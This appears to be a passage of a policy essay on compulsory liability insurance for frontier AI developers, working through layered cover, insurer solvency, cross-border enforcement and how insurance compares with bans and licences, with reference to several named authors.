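A government could combine these sources of money. Suppose it required $50 billion of cover for every frontier developer and arranged it in this order:

- $1 billion of commercial insurance
- $4 billion from an industry mutual, already paid in
- $20 billion in charges on ten developers, at $2 billion each
- $25 billion from a state guarantee.

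The next table shows what victims would receive after a $50 billion accident. In the middle column, the state owes only its own layer. In the last column, it must also cover any shortfall in the other layers, as under Article VII.

| What goes wrong | State owes only its layer | State also replaces missing money |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| The commercial insurer fails | $49 billion | $50 billion, of which the state pays $26 billion |
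| Two developers are bankrupt | $46 billion | $50 billion, of which the state pays $29 billion |
| The state refuses to pay | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| All three happen | $20 billion | $20 billion |

In this case, victims lose only 2% of their compensation if the commercial insurer can't pay, but smaller accidents are probably much more common. If an accident did $900 million of damage and the mutual covered only losses above $1 billion, victims would get nothing from these layers if the commercial insurer failed. The mutual's contract should therefore require it to pay from the first dollar when the commercial insurer can't.

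Bankrupt developers are a larger danger, especially since the one that caused the accident may be among them. The other eight could cover the missing $4 billion if each owed up to $2.5 billion instead of $2 billion. But if the accident had also cut their income, the higher charge might bankrupt some of them too. A letter of credit would be safer, because a bank would owe the money even if the developer failed.

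If the law spread these charges over time in the same proportion as Price-Anderson does, the ten developers would together pay about $3.1 billion a year, and victims would wait more than six years for the full $20 billion. The state could pay victims immediately and collect from the developers later, but it would bear the loss if more developers went bankrupt.

The layers also divide the benefits of being careful. The developer in the earlier example has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $50 billion loss and could halve that chance for $100 million a year. Its insurer and the mutual are assumed to lower their premiums in line with the risk, and the developer is assumed to owe only its own $2 billion charge beyond those premiums.

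| Who benefits from halving the risk | Money at stake | Expected saving each year |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | $7 billion | $35 million |
| The other nine developers | $18 billion | $90 million |
| Taxpayers | $25 billion | $125 million |

The measure reduces expected harm by $250 million, but the developer won't pay $100 million to save itself $35 million. Its rivals would gain enough to contribute the missing $65 million, which is the kind of cooperation Friedman hopes for. But they would first have to learn that the measure works, and each would prefer the others to pay.

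A free state guarantee would subsidize this developer by $250 million a year (1% of $25 billion). A flat fee of that amount would end the subsidy but leave the developer just as careless, because it would owe the same fee after halving its risk. If the fee fell with the risk, as Trout wants, halving the risk would save the developer another $125 million, and it would adopt the measure without any pressure from its rivals.

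A state's refusal to pay would still do the most damage to victims, and foreigners would be most at risk. Trout's argument that governments can't abandon disaster victims is strongest for a government's own citizens, who can vote. After an accident abroad, politicians might find it popular to keep the $25 billion at home. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring a law, passed before training begins, that establishes the guarantee and authorizes borrowing the money without a further vote. The government could also waive immunity over a named pool of assets in other member countries, so that a court could seize them if the government refused to pay.

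## Would a licence or a ban be easier to enforce?

Instead of requiring insurance, governments could ban the most dangerous AI training, or allow it only under a licence with safety conditions. Under either rule, officials wouldn't have to work out whether a foreign insurer could pay $50 billion.

Peter McCluskey seems to give two answers in his 2023 post comparing insurance with a ban. He wrote that an international insurance agreement would face difficulties beyond those of a direct ban, because some countries would allow fly-by-night insurers. But he concluded that an insurance requirement would be only a little harder to implement than a pause or ban.

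Both can be true if a licence and a ban require mostly the same work. Under either rule, officials have to define dangerous research, find the people doing it and deal with those who move abroad. McCluskey expected most of the trouble with an insurance rule to come from telling risky software from safe software, which a ban also requires. An insurance rule adds the task of checking insurers. He didn't explain why he thought this task was small, and the failures in Romania, Florida and shipping suggest that it can be large.

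### McCluskey's scenarios

McCluskey gave a probability to each of several ways an insurance agreement could turn out, and called the numbers vague intuitions. All of them are conditional on countries having already agreed to require strict liability for foom-like accidents, and he didn't estimate how likely that agreement is.

| Outcome | Chance | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to sell cover, and the damages that courts award keep rising |
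| Leaky ban | 55% | Leading laboratories postpone large training runs, while some start-ups get around the rule |
| The outcome he hopes for | 10% | Development slows by a year or two, and developers do more safety research |
| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can buy cover |
| Little effect | 20% | Many companies carry on regardless of the cost |

In the outcome he hopes for, insurers at first want more than $10 billion for a policy. A year later one sells for $5 billion, and six months after that several sell for $3 billion.

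McCluskey put the combined probability of the two kinds of ban at 60%, so he thought an insurance requirement would most likely work as a ban. CSIS similarly says that many ordinary American businesses effectively can't do anything they can't insure. If developers couldn't buy the cover, governments would have to stop them from training without it, just as they would under a ban. McCluskey compared the likely evasion to Uber and Airbnb, which competed with taxis and hotels without meeting the formal definition of either. He guessed that a ban some developers evaded would give safety researchers one to five more years but raise the risk that reckless developers would build the most powerful systems, and he couldn't tell whether people would end up safer.

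None of these outcomes includes weak insurers, although he had warned about them. He thought the rule might have little effect if companies could insure themselves or if small companies could compete. It would also have little effect if developers bought insurance that couldn't pay claims, even though every developer would hold a valid certificate. So 20% looks too low for an agreement that let each country approve its own insurers.

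McCluskey also feared that suspicion of such a rule would add to the pressure on China to blockade Taiwan, which would cause a shortage of AI chips. He treated this risk as part of the leaky ban and wasn't sure that choosing insurance over a temporary ban would change it.

### The three rules compared

| | Ban | Licence | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors must observe | Whether anyone is training above the limit | The training, the safety tests and the developer's precautions | The training, the policy, and the finances of the insurer and its reinsurers |
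| When a breach shows | During training, if inspectors can find it | At an inspection, or when a model misbehaves | Often only when a large claim goes unpaid |
| Who judges safety | Governments, when they set the limit | Officials or licensed auditors | Insurers, when they set premiums and conditions |
| What a cheating country gains | A lead over rivals that have stopped | Faster and cheaper development | Cheaper policies for its developers and business for its insurers |
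| Harms no one can pay for | Prevented if the ban works | Reduced if the licence requires the right precautions | Barely reflected in the premium |

A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors can look for it while it is happening, though they may miss a well-hidden data centre. A worthless insurance policy, however, can look just like a sound one until somebody examines the insurer's finances. Suppose ten developers each have a 1% chance a year of causing a huge loss, and none of their insurers could pay for it. There is about a 60% chance that five years will pass without a loss that exposes any of those insurers.

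Countries would have to agree on technical limits before they could enforce a ban, and on safety tests before they could issue comparable licences. An insurance treaty also needs a threshold for who must insure, but a badly chosen one does less damage. A ban would stop a harmless model that exceeds the threshold, while an insurer that can tell the model is harmless would charge little to cover it. The treaty also doesn't have to define a safe model, because insurers make that judgement.

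A country can gain far more by breaking a ban than by approving bad insurance. Suppose a secret training programme is worth $20 billion to a country. If other countries found out, it would lose that gain and another $30 billion in trade. Cheating pays, on average, if the chance of discovery is below 40%. In the earlier example, a developer saves about $0.5 billion a year by replacing its $500 million sound policy with a $5 million weak one. With the same $30 billion penalty, even a 2% chance of discovery would make its country's expected loss larger than that saving.

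But other governments are unlikely to impose $30 billion of sanctions over an insurance policy. If the penalty were $1 billion, the chance of discovery would have to be about one in three, which is hard to achieve when the certificate looks genuine.

### Who should judge a developer's safety?

A licensing authority needs experts who understand frontier models, and most of them work for developers. One answer is to license private auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such auditors, who would report to federal officials.

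Weil objects to letting developers choose and pay their auditors, because they can choose lenient ones. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could withdraw a lenient auditor's licence, but to recognise leniency it would need the technical expertise it had hoped to get from the auditors.

He argues for using insurers instead, citing Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing company. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who paid when buildings burned and so needed honest tests of electrical equipment. But the comparison works only if the insurer can pay. An insurer that cannot pay has as little reason to judge risks accurately as a lenient auditor, and under a weak treaty a developer could choose such an insurer abroad.

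### Cyber insurance as a warning

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to help the cyber insurance market grow. It hoped that insurers would make companies improve their security, much as fire insurers encourage them to install sprinklers. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that cyber insurance largely failed to do this and that AI insurance will probably fail in the same way.

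Cyber insurers relied mainly on long questionnaires to assess a company's security. A company could truthfully answer that its staff needed a second proof of identity besides a password, yet have forgotten to switch this on for some old accounts. Because security was so hard to assess, most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry. A company that spent more on security had little hope of a lower premium.

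The cyber insurance market still grew. Abraham and Sharkey value the US market at $16.6 billion in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But an insurer can make money from cyber policies without making its customers' computers any safer.

Competition discouraged closer checks, because insurers feared losing customers to rivals that asked fewer questions. Insurers also failed to learn which precautions worked, as Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. After an attack, the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes didn't want a record of which safeguards had been in place, in case the victims sued. Schwarcz and Wolff make an exception for frequent and visible AI accidents, such as crashes of self-driving cars, because insurers can collect good data on those.

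They conclude that governments should require companies to report harms and carry out tests and audits, instead of waiting for insurers to require them to. They also concede that regulators would struggle with many of the same questions, including which safeguards to require. Their evidence therefore supports compulsory reporting more strongly than a full licensing system, since an inspector can check whether a company filed a report even when nobody agrees on how to make its model safe.

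### Reasons not to look for danger

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that liability can discourage developers from looking for risks and disclosing them. A developer that investigates harm its model may have caused could help the victims win their case. This matters more for AI than for most industries, because governments depend on developers for much of what they know about the technology.

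He also warns that a developer facing ruin may take bigger risks. Suppose a developer with $10 billion is waiting for a $50 billion judgment. It could start a project with a 5% chance of earning $60 billion and a 95% chance of losing $5 billion. It would normally refuse, because the expected loss is $1.75 billion. But the judgment will bankrupt it anyway, and success would leave it with $20 billion after paying the victims, so its owners now have a reason to gamble. A $50 billion insurance policy would remove that reason only if the insurer could pay the judgment.

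Ramakrishnan considers several remedies. Courts could award extra damages against developers that failed to look for harm, and directors could be personally liable for a catastrophe if they hadn't hired independent investigators. He doubts these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require developers to investigate and reduce risks, with independent officials or private experts checking their work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he thought detailed regulation might be premature, but he changed his mind because highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

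### What Trout and Weil reply

Trout, who works for an AI insurer, answers that even crude premiums discourage risky activity. If a premium rises with the size of a developer's operations, the developer pays more to expand, although it gets no discount for being careful. He also says cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic protections to require.

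Cyber insurers have also kept their total losses under control. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet claims across the industry came to only 32.4% of premiums, according to Trout. This is good evidence that insurers can stay solvent in a new market, though he notes that they also excluded many catastrophes from coverage. He accepts that it does little to show whether they can tell careful customers from careless ones, which is Schwarcz and Wolff's main objection.

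Trout doesn't think that just any insurance requirement would make AI safer. If the law demanded about $100 million of cover from many businesses and accepted any insurer, he would expect insurers to exclude catastrophes and put little effort into assessing the rest. The requirement he proposes has much stricter conditions:

- It applies only to the few developers at the frontier.
- It covers named catastrophes, which insurers may not exclude.
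- Each developer needs about $2 billion of cover or more.
- The insurer must have a high financial rating, and pure captives don't count.

Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell policies much above $500 million, so Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. If they didn't, the government would make insurers set up a joint pool. The mutual or pool would probably be the only seller of this cover, so developers couldn't switch to a more lenient insurer.

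These conditions would be hard to meet across borders. The United States and China are unlikely to trust a single insurer to inspect their leading laboratories. If each country used its own insurers, it would again have to trust the other's supervisors. Trout suspects that many low-rated insurers would stay out of such a new market even without a rating requirement. But some firms sold doubtful cover to tankers, which suggests that some would be willing to enter this market too.

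Trout is closer to his critics on regulation than he first appears. He points out that nuclear insurers' inspections supplement government inspections, and that private oversight works better when the government might intervene. Insurers have also developed safety measures and then lobbied governments to require them, as they did with airbags.

Weil defends liability more strongly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulation arrives. But he accepts in *The limits of liability* (2024) that liability alone can't solve problems such as the undersupply of public goods, and he would keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

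### When each would be easier to enforce

A ban would be easiest to enforce while dangerous training still needs a large data centre and all the main AI powers want it to stop. Inspectors would have one activity to look for and no insurers to assess. Enforcement would get harder as developers learned to train equally capable models with less computing power. The ban would probably fail if a major power came to believe it could win the AI race by cheating.

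A licence gives countries less reason to cheat than a ban does, because their developers can keep working. It is enforceable where governments agree on the tests and have experts who don't depend on the developers. Some conditions, such as keeping records of what a model did, are already easy to check, but nobody has a reliable test for whether a model will never escape human control.

Compulsory insurance would be easiest to enforce when losses are frequent enough to show which insurers pay and small enough for insurers to afford. It also suits countries that disagree about what makes a model safe but can agree on what makes an insurer solvent. McCluskey's view that compulsory insurance is only a little harder to enforce than a ban seems reasonable for accidents costing a few hundred million dollars. That view looks too optimistic for the $10 billion to $100 billion of cover he wanted, because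 few insurers could honestly promise such sums and a government could approve a bad policy without visibly breaking the agreement.

Governments could also make insurance a condition of a licence. AI Frontiers suggests doing this with catastrophe bonds, which hold the money from the start. The licensing authority would check the cover before training began, while it could still refuse permission. It could also turn down a project whose worst accident no insurer could pay for, even if the developer had an insurance certificate. This would take more work than any one of the rules alone, and a country that wanted to protect its own developers could still issue licences too easily.
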